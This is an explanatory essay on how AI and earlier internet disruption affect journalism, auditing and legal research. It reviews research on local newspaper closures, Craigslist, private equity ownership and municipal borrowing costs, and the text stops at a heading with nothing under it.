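# AI automation and the watchdog professions: journalism, auditing and legal research

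## What watchdog professions do, who pays for them, and the argument that AI weakens them

A watchdog profession is an occupation whose work exposes or checks the conduct of powerful institutions, such as governments, companies, police forces and hospitals. Investigative reporters, auditors and the legal researchers who prepare lawsuits all do this work. Some see themselves as critics of power, though most auditors probably do not. All of them uncover information that somebody powerful might prefer to keep quiet, and somebody has to pay them while they investigate.

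Artificial intelligence may disrupt both the work of watchdog professions and their funding. AI systems answer questions that once sent readers to a newspaper, and they read contracts, ledgers and court documents faster than any junior employee can. It is unclear whether powerful institutions will end up under less public scrutiny or more. The companies that build AI are among the institutions that need watching, so the outcome will also affect how much outsiders know about them.

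Loss of income, loss of jobs and loss of scrutiny are different things, though discussions often treat them as one. A newspaper with a patient owner can lose income for years and keep its reporters. An audit firm can cut staff and catch more errors if the software that replaces them is good enough. Only the loss of scrutiny harms the public directly, and it is the hardest to measure because there is no record of misconduct that nobody found.

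### The reporter, the auditor and the paralegal

A reporter on a local paper sits through council meetings, requests records, and might notice that a road contract went to the mayor's brother-in-law. Her work serves her readers and, in effect, every resident of the town. Advertisers and readers pay for it, and in the United States, advertisers paid the larger share for most of the twentieth century.

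An auditor checks whether a company's accounts match what it owns, owes and earns. For example, the auditor checks whether the stock is really in the warehouse and whether the customers who supposedly owe money exist. Shareholders and lenders rely on the result. The company pays for the audit because the law requires it to have one.

A paralegal does legal work under a lawyer's supervision, and in a large lawsuit much of that work is reading. During discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents, she may go through a hundred thousand e-mails to find the one in which an engineer warned about a faulty part. She does this work for the client, who pays the law firm by the hour or gives it a share of any winnings (a contingency fee), unless legal aid pays with public money.

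### Why a town does not pay for its own reporter

Accountability reporting is journalism that examines how governments, companies and other institutions use their power. It is a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so the market supplies too little of it. A hypothetical newspaper in a town of 40,000 people shows how the industry overcame this problem for so long.

| One year at an invented newspaper | $ thousand |
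|---|---|
| Classified advertising | 1,800 |
| Other advertising | 2,000 |
| Subscriptions and copy sales | 1,200 |
| **Total income** | **5,000** |
| Printing and delivery | 2,000 |
| Selling advertisements, offices, management | 1,300 |
| Sport, features, listings and other news | 1,000 |
| Accountability reporting | 400 |
| **Total costs** | **4,700** |
| **Profit** | **300** |

Suppose the accountability desk stops one padded contract a year, saving the town $1.2 million. That is $30 for each resident, against a cost of $10 each. Yet hardly anyone has a reason to pay for the desk, because residents who never open the paper save the same $30 as subscribers, and no single subscription determines whether the desk survives. If 300 people subscribe only because of the desk, at $200 a year, it brings in $60,000 and loses $340,000.

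Classified advertising covers the gap. People who advertise a used car in the paper want to reach buyers, but their money also helps pay for a council reporter. This is a cross-subsidy, in which the profit from one activity pays for another. It lasts as long as the paper has few rivals for the car advertisements and an owner who wants to keep the council desk, out of conviction or for prestige.

If the paper then loses $1.2 million of its classified income and saves perhaps $200,000 on handling and printing the advertisements, its $300,000 profit becomes a $700,000 loss. Closing the accountability desk improves the accounts by $340,000, while cutting the same amount from sport might lose almost as much in subscriptions. The owner closes the desk, which is sensible for the paper but costs the residents $1.2 million a year. Real newspapers are less simple, and a good investigation can build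 a reputation that sells copies for decades, but the work is still worth more to a town than the paper can collect for it.

Auditing and litigation also benefit people who don't pay for them, but each is funded in a different way. Any investor can read a listed company's audit report for free, so legislatures require the company to pay for the audit. Lawsuits go ahead because the client wants compensation, and everyone else can freely use any documents that become public along the way. These arrangements affect how technology threatens each profession. AI can hardly take away auditors' income while the law requires companies to pay for audits, but it can take over auditors' tasks. Local reporters, by contrast, can lose their income to a technology that does none of their work.

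### The argument in steps

The case that AI weakens the watchdogs runs as follows.

1. AI diverts the income that paid for watchdog work, or it takes over tasks within that work.
2. Watchdog organisations therefore employ and train fewer people.
3. Fewer people find less misconduct.
4. Powerful institutions come to expect that nobody will catch them, and they behave worse.

Each step can fail. If software cuts the price of reading documents to a fifth, a law firm may accept cases it used to turn away and need more staff to run them. The move from step 2 to step 3 assumes that each person finds about as much as before. If ten reporters who each expose three abuses a year are replaced by five with good software who each expose six, half the jobs are gone but the total is still thirty.

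The last step depends on how likely managers and officials think they are to be caught. Suppose a company can save $1.5 million by falsifying safety tests but would lose $10 million if the fraud came out. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $2 million, which is more than the company would save. At 10%, the expected loss falls to $1 million and cheating becomes profitable. A smaller fall, to 16%, would still leave the company better off being honest, so a moderate loss of scrutiny may have no effect for a while and then a large one. Beliefs can also lag behind the facts. Out of habit, a council may behave well for years after its last regular reporter leaves. A company that thinks any outsider with an AI system could search its records may become more careful, even if fewer people are looking. Regulators, police, rivals and disgruntled employees also expose wrongdoing, and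 they may or may not make up for a missing reporter.

A fall in the number of published scandals could mean that institutions have become more honest or that nobody is checking them. Good tests therefore use measures that do not depend on the watchdog's own output, such as what lenders charge a city or what regulators find in a company.

### Lost income, replaced tasks and a flood of material

AI can set the argument going by three routes, which call for different remedies.

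In the example of the invented newspaper, AI weakens the paper by reducing its income. When an AI system answers a reader's question, the reader does not visit the publisher's site, and the publisher sells neither an advertisement nor a subscription. The quality of AI's own journalism hardly matters. A newsroom cannot protect itself by refusing to use AI, because its readers can still use it.

When software takes over tasks inside an organisation, such as reading documents, comparing figures or drafting routine stories, managers decide whether to spend the savings on more investigation or keep them. Scrutiny could therefore increase or decrease at first. The slower danger is to the training pipeline, the junior jobs in which a profession's future senior members learn to judge evidence. An audit trainee who has matched several thousand invoices to deliveries has some sense of what a false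 one looks like. If software does the matching, the firm saves her salary now but may lack an experienced partner fifteen years later, and its accounts won't show the problem in the meantime. A single firm can't easily fix this, because a rival can hire away the people it has trained.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes an even earlier form of the problem, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop putting money and years into skills they expect machines to take over, before the machines can do the work. If a forecast persuades a student not to study accountancy, the profession loses a potential recruit even if the forecast proves wrong.

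Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reported a prediction by Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, that as AI spreads, the bar and the bench may shrink to a more thoroughly trained "expert cadre" that supervises the machines. He wants future lawyers to train without AI so that they can do that job. Such a cadre might scrutinise well, but somebody would have to pay for the years trainees spend doing by hand what a program does in minutes, and clients have no obvious reason to do so.

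A flood of AI-written messages increases the time it takes to find each sound tip. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 tips a week, ten of them sound, and spends half an hour checking each. That takes 50 hours, or five hours per sound tip. If AI-written messages raise the total to 1,000 and only ten are still sound, each sound tip takes 50 hours to find. A newsroom with 100 hours available could check a fifth of the tips and would find, on average, two of the ten sound ones, so scrutiny would fall by four fifths even though income and staff had not changed.

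In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) base this part of their case on Brandolini's law, a rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes about ten times the effort of producing it. They grant that the internet had produced a glut of information before generative AI. In *Will AI Replace Lawyers?*, Lee discusses a legal example, a 300-page ChatGPT skeleton argument. A skeleton argument is supposed to be a brief outline of one side's case. One reply is that software can sort the text too. How much the added volume matters then depends on whether sorting becomes as easy as writing, and nobody can settle that by reasoning alone.

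### What the main positions predict

Hartzog and Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, are the most pessimistic. They argue that AI damages institutions, by which they mean the shared norms, roles and habits that make a field such as law or journalism work, rather than a particular newspaper or court. In their view, AI by its design erodes expertise, cuts short the deliberation in which people question a decision, and isolates colleagues from one another. They see a problem for expertise whether the AI is right or wrong. When it is right, the people around it lose skill and standing, and the organisation loses the knowledge that one employee passes on to the next. When it is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the damage.

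They also argue that good reporting takes courage because it often risks angering powerful people, while software has nothing to lose and no reason to defy a superior. Their example from outside journalism is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders and did not pass on a false alarm of an American missile attack. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and want bans on some uses, such as facial recognition surveillance, instead of ethics principles and risk management.

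Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion requires. In one study they cite, knowledge workers reported how much mental effort they put in when they used AI. In another, people gave their views of colleagues who had sent them useless AI-written work, and 42% thought those colleagues less trustworthy. Neither study measured whether an institution did its job worse. Parts of the argument also rely on supposed limits of the technology, such as an inability to produce original ideas, that have become less plausible. This doesn't refute the dilemma about expertise, because one half of it assumes that the AI is right. The dilemma predicts that scrutiny will decline wherever watchdogs rely heavily on AI, even if their income and staffing hold steady. A newsroom or audit firm that used AI heavily for years, found more problems than before and kept its skills would be evidence against that prediction.

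Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the argument that AI weakens institutions compares AI with institutions as they ought to be, such as journalism as democracy's watchdog, rather than as they are. His objection appears in the abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Paul Horwitz, who reviewed Perlman's reply and the piece it answers for Jotwell in April 2026, quotes Perlman's best example, which is that people who cannot afford a lawyer usually get no help at all if they don't use imperfect help from AI. Horwitz also notes that Suffolk is enthusiastic about AI and that Claude helped Perlman draft the reply. Horwitz suspects that AI is speeding up damage to institutions that was already under way. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for local news, which was in steep decline before AI chatbots appeared.

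Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and states serve human interests, to the extent that they do, partly because people control them explicitly, such as through voting and consumer choice, but mostly because they have always needed people to run them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work needs them to be able to work, whereas states funded by oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens. States also rely on police officers, who can refuse an order. Even if no AI system rebels, this dependence weakens as AI replaces people, and competition pushes out organisations that insist on keeping humans in charge.

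Kulveit and colleagues do not write about auditors or reporters in particular, but their argument extends to both professions and their sources. An accounts clerk whose boss asks her to backdate an invoice can refuse or call a journalist. A company that runs its accounts with software and three managers has fewer people who might do either, and a fully staffed newsroom would not replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the remaining officials and oversight boards may lose real control over systems too complex for them to review, or may need even more AI to do the reviewing. One sign of this would therefore be a check that continues formally but no longer has consequences. Another would be a fall in training investment before any automation is proven. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and historical analogies, and reports no measurements of the process. *Why do we need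 social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Susskind and Susskind (2018) take the most favourable view of automation in *The Future of the Professions*. They argue that professions exist because nobody can know everything. Under a "grand bargain", society gave doctors, lawyers and others exclusive rights to certain work, and in return they looked after a body of practical knowledge. Susskind and Susskind think this bargain now serves people badly, because most people cannot afford a first-rate professional or any professional at all, the methods are outdated, and outsiders cannot follow the work. They argue that technology could spread the knowledge far more widely.

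They also insist on looking at tasks rather than whole jobs. Entire professions do not vanish overnight; some tasks go to machines, some go to less qualified people with better tools, and new tasks appear. They expect professionals to move into different work without mass unemployment in the medium term, and machines to take over more and more in the long run. They are not persuaded by appeals to human judgement, because people want judgement to deal with uncertainty, and a machine may handle uncertainty better by quite different means. Richard Susskind still holds this view. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reported his argument that lawyers are wrong to expect the need for judgement to keep AI from most of their role.

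Susskind and Susskind's argument implies fewer traditional jobs for the watchdogs and wider access to their services, for instance more lawsuits by people who could not have brought one before. This fits legal help better than auditing or journalism. A tenant with a bad landlord wants legal help and will use a cheap version of it, but a company does not want a harsher audit and a mayor does not want a better-informed reporter, so lower costs alone do not produce tougher audits or better reporting. In one of their examples, the Associated Press, a news agency, used algorithms to produce fifteen times as many company earnings reports as its financial journalists had, but such reports restate figures that the companies publish themselves. Susskind and Susskind also warn that large technology companies could replace the professions as gatekeepers of expertise. That risk is greater for watchdogs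 than for other professions because an investigator may be using the software of the same AI company they are examining.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect institutions, more than the technology, to determine how quickly AI changes society. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced their new research organisation STABL, sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. People who take only its power seriously expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, while those who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them. The three researchers take both seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*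 (2025), describing it as a technology that could be transformative and still normal.

Kapoor and colleagues think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they cite bans on AI legal advice as a case where protecting the status quo does harm. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Watchdog work includes many tasks of both kinds, from matching invoices to deliveries, which is easy to verify, to deciding which company deserves a closer look, which is open-ended.

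Their view predicts that change will be slow and uneven, and will depend more on each profession's rules and habits than on the release of new models. Auditing, which is required by law and governed by standards, should change late and in ways that fit those rules. The rapid collapse of a profession with strong legal protection would be evidence against their view. News publishing is a harder case for it, because the bottlenecks they describe slow an organisation's own use of AI but do little to protect a newspaper from changes in how its readers behave and how a search engine works.

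## How US local newspapers lost their income

Advertisers began moving from US newspapers to the internet in the late 1990s. The decline that followed is the best-measured case of a watchdog profession losing its income.

Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism count the country's local news outlets every year. In October 2026 they found about 5,400 newspapers, 40% fewer than the nearly 9,000 in 2004 (Medill Local News Initiative, *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss*, 2026). Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 papers closed. The country now has 238 news deserts, Medill's term for counties with no locally based source of news. That is 26 more than a year earlier, the largest annual rise in at least five years.

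PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025) gave 213 news deserts for 2025, while the 2026 figures imply 212. The 170 closures cover about 14 months, or roughly 146 a year, so closures rose only modestly from the 136 that Poynter (2025) reported for the year before. The number of news deserts rose faster, probably because so many counties (1,524 in 2025) had only one source of news left.

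Newspaper jobs have disappeared faster than newspapers. Fortune (2025), citing Medill figures that run through 2024, reported that newspaper employment fell from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,550. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* cites a newer federal series, with 85,700 jobs in December 2024 and a preliminary 78,800 a year later, a fall of 8%. These totals include printers and advertising sales staff. For journalists alone, Fortune (2023) reported a loss of 43,000 jobs since 2005, or two thirds of the 2005 total.

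### Craigslist and the politics desk

In 2000 US newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers. Classified advertisements brought in 40% of the advertising income, or about a third of the total. By 2010 advertising income had fallen to $26 billion. In the usual account, losing advertisers leads owners to cut staff, the paper covers less, and readers who notice cancel, which reduces the paper's income further and continues the cycle. This account is hard to test because the internet was changing readers' habits at the same time, so a paper that lost both advertisers and readers after 2000 might have lost the readers first.

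Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, separated the effect of losing classified income from the effect of competing with online news by studying Craigslist, a website where people post classified advertisements, mostly for free. When Craigslist arrived in a town, it took classified income from the local paper, but it carried no news or display advertising. It started in San Francisco in 1995 and had reached 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008.

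Because Craigslist arrived in different places at different times, the three researchers could use difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If papers in counties newly served by Craigslist go from 22 listed jobs to 19, while similar papers elsewhere go from 22 to 21, the method attributes two of the three lost jobs to Craigslist.

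The comparison would be misleading if Craigslist had picked places where newspapers were already in trouble. Djourelova, Durante and Martin checked for this in the 2021 draft of their study. Craigslist came earlier to counties with more people and better internet access, but after the researchers controlled for both, the local paper's staff, circulation and reliance on classifieds did not predict when it came. Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, also took so little interest in profit that eBay, a shareholder, sued him over it, which makes it less likely that Craigslist chose places by how vulnerable their newspapers were.

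The researchers then divided the newspapers by whether each had a classified advertising manager in 2000, a sign that it relied on income from classified ads. So two newspapers in towns with equally good internet access might differ mainly in how much income they could lose to Craigslist.

The staff data came from yearbooks covering more than 1,500 daily papers from 1995 to 2010. They listed an average of 21 posts per paper, many of them managers and editors. After Craigslist arrived, the average paper lost 1.2 of these posts, or 6%. Papers that relied on classifieds lost about three more posts than the others, or 14% of the average staff, while the others lost almost none. The papers that relied on classifieds cut editors who covered politics, but the researchers found no significant cuts among sport and entertainment editors. The number of pages did not change, so each remaining editor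 had more to fill.

Coverage of politics shrank too. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) reports that, in the published version of the study, papers mentioned candidates in local congressional races 12% less often after Craigslist arrived, with the sharpest drop before primary elections. The draft had put the fall at around 30% for papers that relied on classifieds and found no fall for national party leaders, whereas the published analysis found similar declines for local, state and national politicians. Both versions found a decline, but its size is less certain, as is the draft's suggestion that papers kept up their coverage of national politics because they could take those stories from news agencies.

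Circulation per head fell by about 4% at the papers that relied on classifieds. Djourelova and colleagues found that the decline came entirely from the kinds of people who tended to read general news rather than classifieds. They identified the two groups from answers to a large consumer survey given before Craigslist spread, and tracked both in later years. People in the affected counties did not make up for the lost reading with national papers, television, radio or news websites.

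Readers might also have left because of higher prices. Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, found that papers reliant on classifieds raised subscription prices after Craigslist arrived, but Djourelova and colleagues, with more complete data, found no such rise.

The researchers also found changes in how people voted where papers had relied on classifieds. Their measure of split voting, in which people choose one party's candidate for president and the other's for Congress, fell by 13% of its average. Ideologically extreme candidates, whom the researchers identified from their donors, became about seven percentage points more likely to win a primary. Martin's explanation is that voters with less information find it harder to tell a moderate from an extremist when both belong to the same party. The draft contains no firm evidence that fewer people voted.

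Mentions of candidates are only a proxy for scrutiny, since a paper can mention a congresswoman every week without checking anything she does. Craigslist also explains only a small part of the industry's losses. The average paper lost 6% of its listed staff positions because of Craigslist, while the industry has lost three quarters of its jobs. Butts adds that Google and Facebook took display advertising. But the order of events matters for any later technology that diverts income. These papers lost money, then political editors, then readers. The researchers found no effect on the number of newspapers, so counting newspapers in 2010 would not have revealed these losses.

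### Papers that investment firms bought

Since 2000, families selling shrinking newspapers have often sold them to private equity funds, which buy companies to raise their value quickly. These funds owned about 5% of US daily newspapers in 2002 and 23% in 2019. In *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership*, Ewens, Gupta and Howell (2022) followed 1,610 daily papers, 262 of which had belonged to a private equity fund at some point. They also used difference-in-differences, with other daily papers as the comparison group.

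After a fund bought a newspaper, the number of reporters fell by 7.3% and the number of editors by 8.9%, while the number of interns and freelancers stayed the same. The paper published 16.7% fewer articles, and the share about local government fell by 10.8% of its average. Together, these declines imply that it published roughly a quarter fewer articles on local government. The share about national politics rose. A fund can run one story about the White House in every paper it owns, but a story about a zoning dispute is useful to only one of them.

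Turnout in elections for county councils and commissions fell by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 9%. The share of people with no opinion of their own member of the House of Representatives rose by two points, while opinions of the president did not change. One would expect this pattern if people had lost local information in particular.

However, the same papers were less likely to close, and their digital circulation appears to have grown, though Ewens and colleagues had digital figures for only a few papers. An owner who cuts the newsroom may keep open a paper that would have closed under an owner who didn't. Counts of surviving newspapers therefore make these purchases look better for scrutiny than they were.

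Funds might also pick papers that were already declining, where any owner would have made the same cuts. The lower closure rate is evidence against this, though Ewens and colleagues do not regard it as conclusive. Peterson and Dunaway (2023) reached a similar result with different data in *The New News Barons*. They used media directories to measure newsroom staff at 211 major papers between 2005 and 2022, and estimated that an investment owner cut nine reporters and editors per paper, or 14% of the average staff.

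Ewens and colleagues' data end in 2019, so the effect on survival may not last. Dick Tofel, a consultant who co-founded the investigative outlet ProPublica, told the Medill Local News Initiative that he expects metropolitan papers owned by financial firms to go out of business, because the way their owners run them offers no real prospect of long-term profit. So far, most closures have been of small papers. According to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025), small independent owners, often families, were closing papers at an alarming pace compared with large investment companies. Each of these closures leaves the big owners with a larger share of the remaining papers. The Courier-Herald, a local paper in Washington state, reported from the 2025 Medill count that chains now own 53% of US newspapers and that fewer than 15% of dailies are independent.

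### How much of the decline AI could explain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it could hardly have done much to a local paper's accounts within a year. By late 2023, the US had lost nearly a third of its newspapers and more than 70% of newspaper employees since 2005, according to The Daily Northwestern (2023). Just under 3,000 papers had closed by then, and the total reached about 3,650 by August 2026, so roughly four fifths of the closures came before generative AI could have been an important cause.

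The pace of closures has risen gradually, from about two papers a week in 2022 to 2.5 in 2023 and 2024, 2.6 in the year to autumn 2025 and 2.8 in the period the 2026 report covers.

Even the latest losses have causes that have little to do with AI. The price of newsprint rose nearly 18% over the year, about five times the rate of inflation, partly because US mills had closed or switched to other products. By April only one US producer remained. Analysts expected newspaper revenue to fall about 5% in 2026, with print advertising weak and digital income growing more slowly. Some owners retired and could not find a buyer.

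The invented newspaper described earlier, with an income of $5 million and a profit of $300,000, would have made a loss in such a year. A 5% fall in income costs it $250,000. If newsprint makes up a quarter of its $2 million bill for printing and delivery, an 18% price rise costs another $90,000. The paper now loses $40,000 a year, even without losing any readers to chatbots.

Visits to local newspapers' websites have dropped by half, according to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), so AI may still account for part of the slowdown in digital income. AI's effect will be harder to isolate than Craigslist's was. Craigslist opened in one place after another over many years, but chatbots became available in every county at about the same time, so there are no unaffected towns to use for comparison.

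### Startups, donors and public money

The Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) identified 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026. Most are digital, and 75 appeared in the past year, when more than twice as many papers closed. The number of openings also overstates the gain, because startups close too. In 2023 Tim Franklin, who leads Medill's local news work, said that about as many local digital startups had closed as had opened over the previous five years.

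Some of the new outlets do excellent accountability reporting. Mississippi Today, a nonprofit news site, won the 2023 Pulitzer Prize for local reporting. But the Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) found that the startups are heavily clustered in urban areas and too few to offset the losses elsewhere. Philanthropy has helped to pay for many of them, and a city has more potential donors and subscribers than a farming county with 6,000 residents.

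State governments have begun to help fund local news. Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for such support, counts more than $129 million from six states between 2020 and 2025, and $74 million so far for 2026. By comparison, the newspaper industry's yearly advertising income fell by $23 billion between 2000 and 2010, about 300 times the 2026 figure.

Illinois introduced a refundable tax credit for outlets that employ local journalists, which Rebuild Local News describes as the first in the country. The credit paid out more than $4 million and supported over 260 jobs at 120 outlets, or about $15,000 a job. That is well below a journalist's salary, and some of those journalists would presumably have kept their jobs without the credit. For comparison, the state lost about 4,600 newspaper jobs in the decade to 2023, according to NPR Illinois (2024).

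There is little evidence that any of this restores coverage. Rebuild Local News and the software company Muck Rack estimate how many local journalists work in each county, and Rebuild Local News (2026) still found a severe shortage. Steven Waldman, the group's president, said that coverage of education, health care and civic issues was thinning out or disappearing. He has an interest in stressing the need for subsidy, but little reason to play down what existing subsidies have achieved. These figures measure journalists, jobs and dollars rather than coverage. A stronger test would count how often papers reported on their councils before and after the Illinois credit began, both in Illinois and in similar states without a credit, much as Djourelova and colleagues counted mentions of candidates.

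### Southern Illinois in 2026

Thirty of the 170 closures in the 2026 report were in Illinois, twice as many as in Iowa, which had the second most. All thirty were small or medium-size papers. In June, Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen papers, including Monday's Pub in Anna. By the autumn, with statewide elections approaching, there was essentially no local journalism in a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois that crosses five counties, from Alexander in the west to Edwards in the east.

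The closures of 2026 extended earlier gaps in news coverage. Alexander and Edwards, the counties at either end, had already lost their news sources and were on Medill's list of news deserts in 2024. Between 2005 and 2024, Illinois lost 232 newspapers, more than a third of its total.

The region still has a daily, the Southern Illinoisan in Marion, which publishes online every day and prints three editions a week. It has three news reporters and two sports reporters for an area that the Medill Local News Initiative compares in size to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, praised the remaining staff but said of places like Alexander County that "no one's getting there routinely". Most council meetings in Cairo, the county seat, are therefore likely to take place without a reporter present.

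Parker now teaches at Southern Illinois University, where she and a colleague, Julia Rendleman, started a reporting lab that sends students into the region's news deserts. She also writes for Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service run by the Illinois Press Foundation. In late summer the foundation received a $100,000 grant to start Southern Illinois Source with the university's journalism school. The new service began work in October and planned to employ students and freelancers and share its stories with outlets across the state. The grant would pay one or two experienced reporters for a year. The state's tax credit offers these counties little direct help because it goes to outlets that employ journalists, and the counties have hardly any outlets left.

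## What happened where local newspapers closed

Economists have used federal fines, criminal charges and interest rates on public debt to measure how governments and companies behave after a newspaper closes. Most apply difference-in-differences to newspaper closures, as Djourelova and colleagues did to the arrival of Craigslist.

*Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) gives an example of the harm these researchers are looking for. Bell, a poor city of about 37,000 people in Los Angeles County, lost its local paper in the late 1990s. The city had hired Robert Rizzo as its manager in 1993 for $72,000 a year, and by 2010 he was earning $787,637. The police chief earned $457,000, which was 50% more than the police chief of Los Angeles. Los Angeles Times reporters investigated the salaries that July, and two months later the district attorney charged eight officials with stealing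 $5.5 million.

One city is weak evidence about the effects of newspaper closures. Rizzo's raises may have begun before the paper closed, and most cities without a newspaper presumably do not pay their managers this much. To find out whether closures generally make a difference, researchers need many closures and a good estimate of what would have happened had the papers stayed open.

### What lenders charge

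American local governments pay for schools, hospitals and roads by selling municipal bonds, which are loans from investors. Investors who expect waste or default ask for more interest, so Gao and colleagues used the interest rate to measure how much lenders trust a local government. They tracked daily newspapers from 1996 to 2015, identified 204 counties that lost one, and compared the interest on about 350,000 bonds.

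Gao and colleagues compared counties that had lost a newspaper with other counties in the same state and year. They measured how much more interest local governments paid than the rate on a comparable risk-free bond. From three years after the closure, this extra interest was 5.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher in the counties that had lost a paper. The difference was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of a single project such as a hospital. Simply comparing rates before and after a closure would be misleading. After the Cincinnati Post closed at the end of 2007, the extra interest paid by local governments there rose by an average of 66 basis points, but the 2008 financial crisis also made lenders nervous everywhere.

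A regional slump could still both close a newspaper and raise rates. The researchers therefore matched each county that lost a paper with a neighbouring county of similar population that had its own paper. A slump that hit both counties could explain only the rise they shared. Rates rose by 6.4 basis points where the paper closed and did not change significantly next door. The difference between the two changes was 7.3 basis points. The neighbour is a fair comparison because about 82% of a paper's copies sell in its home county, so the closure took little local news away from people next door.

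The study's best-known figure is an extra cost of $650,000 per bond issue. An average issue was about $65 million, and ten basis points (0.1%) of that is $65,000 a year. Gao and colleagues multiplied this by ten years, the average duration of the bonds. Duration is the average time a lender waits to be paid, weighted by the size of each payment. It is shorter than the average maturity of about 13 years because interest is paid before the bonds mature. The ten basis points are the effect for revenue bonds. The effect for all bonds together is 5.5 basis points, which adds about $36,000 a year, or $360,000 in total. Even at this lower estimate, the extra cost of two such issues would be more each year than a reporter's typical salary of around $60,000.

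Economic decline is a poor explanation for some of the other results. Rates did not rise significantly in counties that had at least four papers before one closed, although a slump should have affected those counties too. Nor did they rise significantly when the closure was a merger, after which many reporters presumably kept working. Before 2008, closures had no significant effect on insured bonds, whose buyers would get their money back even if the local government wasted it.

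Comparing a county with its neighbour is less helpful if the trouble is confined to one county, such as the loss of its largest employer. Gao and colleagues controlled for income, population and employment, and then used the arrival of Craigslist, which could close a newspaper but should not affect a county's bonds directly. After Craigslist opened within 30 miles, the probability that a county had lost a paper rose by about ten percentage points and interest rates rose by about four basis points. They present this as consistent with their main result, but the two figures are not comparable. If Craigslist closed a paper in only one county in ten, and those closures caused the entire rise in rates, each closure must have added about 44 basis points, far more than any of their other tests suggest. Craigslist probably raised borrowing costs in some other way as well, perhaps by weakening papers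 that stayed open, which are known to have lost political editors because of it.

The effect also depends heavily on the type of bond. General obligation bonds, which a government repays from taxes, made up half of the sample, and for them the effect was 2.1 basis points, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the idea that reporters matter most where a single project's money could be misused, but it also means that much local borrowing may cost no more after a newspaper closes.

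Local government also seemed to grow. After a closure, government employees' share of all wages in the county was 1.3 percentage points higher, or $1.4 million in the median county. There were about four more government employees per 1,000 residents, and the deficit was $53 higher per resident. Gao and colleagues interpret this as inefficiency. However, they compared these counties with all others in the same year, and they did not repeat the separate check for earlier differences that they used for interest rates, so some of these governments may have been larger before the closures. The additional employees could also be nurses or teachers whom residents wanted.

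Lenders might also charge more because they know less about a county that no longer has a paper, even if its officials behave as well as before. Gao and colleagues found some evidence for this. The prices investors received for the same new bond varied about 5% more after a closure. Taxpayers pay the extra interest either way, but worse government may explain only part of it.

### The $1.1 billion estimate

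Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* extends these results to the whole country. Matthew Baker, the group's research director, wrote it with Dermot Murphy, one of the three researchers behind the original study. They estimate that local governments in places without a newspaper pay $1.1 billion a year in extra interest.

Baker and Murphy show the calculation for Colorado, which issued $13.89 billion of municipal bonds in 2025. About 31.5% of its people live in counties without a newspaper, so the calculation assigns 31.5% of the borrowing, or $4.38 billion, to those counties. A municipal bond lasts about 11 years on average, so if the state borrows the same amount every year, these counties owe $48.2 billion at any one time. Extra interest of 8.6 basis points on that sum comes to $41.5 million a year.

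The 8.6 basis points is a weighted average of 11 for revenue bonds and 5 for general obligation bonds. The original study does not support the 5, since its estimate for general obligation bonds was 2.1 and not statistically significant. Replacing the 5 with 2.1 or zero modestly reduces the national total, to about $950 million or about $840 million respectively.

The choice of counties matters more. Baker and Murphy count about 2,000 counties as news deserts, while Medill counts 238. Baker and Murphy's count is higher because they use the original study's newspaper data, which cover only dailies, so a county with a good weekly can count as a desert. In the original study, Gao and colleagues left out 1,863 counties that had no daily at any time between 1996 and 2015, because such counties tend to be small and thinly populated. Most of the 2,000 therefore seem not to have lost a daily in that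 period. Baker and Murphy still apply the measured effect of losing a newspaper to these counties, although nobody has shown that lenders charge them extra.

Baker and Murphy also assume that borrowing is proportional to population, although a rural county may borrow much less per person than a city with an airport. The original study left out bonds issued by state governments, and the new report does not mention removing them from the state totals. Baker and Murphy acknowledge that their newspaper data are about ten years old and that online outlets may have improved since. They still call the total a lower bound because it excludes other costs, such as higher taxes and corruption. Those omissions could make the total too low, but the costs it does include could easily be overestimated.

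According to the report, a subsidy of $900 million a year could pay for 15,000 reporters and return 22% if it eliminated the whole $1.1 billion. But in the original study, interest rates fell by only one basis point in 42 counties that gained a newspaper, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the new papers being fairly small compared with the ones that had closed. A subsidy for new outlets would face the same difficulty, at least at first.

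Harvey, a suburb of Chicago, had no dedicated newspaper for decades, and between 2008 and 2010 its officials diverted at least $1.7 million borrowed for a hotel development. Harvey had also stopped commissioning the annual audits that state law required, so the lack of a newspaper may not have been the main problem.

### Fines and pollution at local plants

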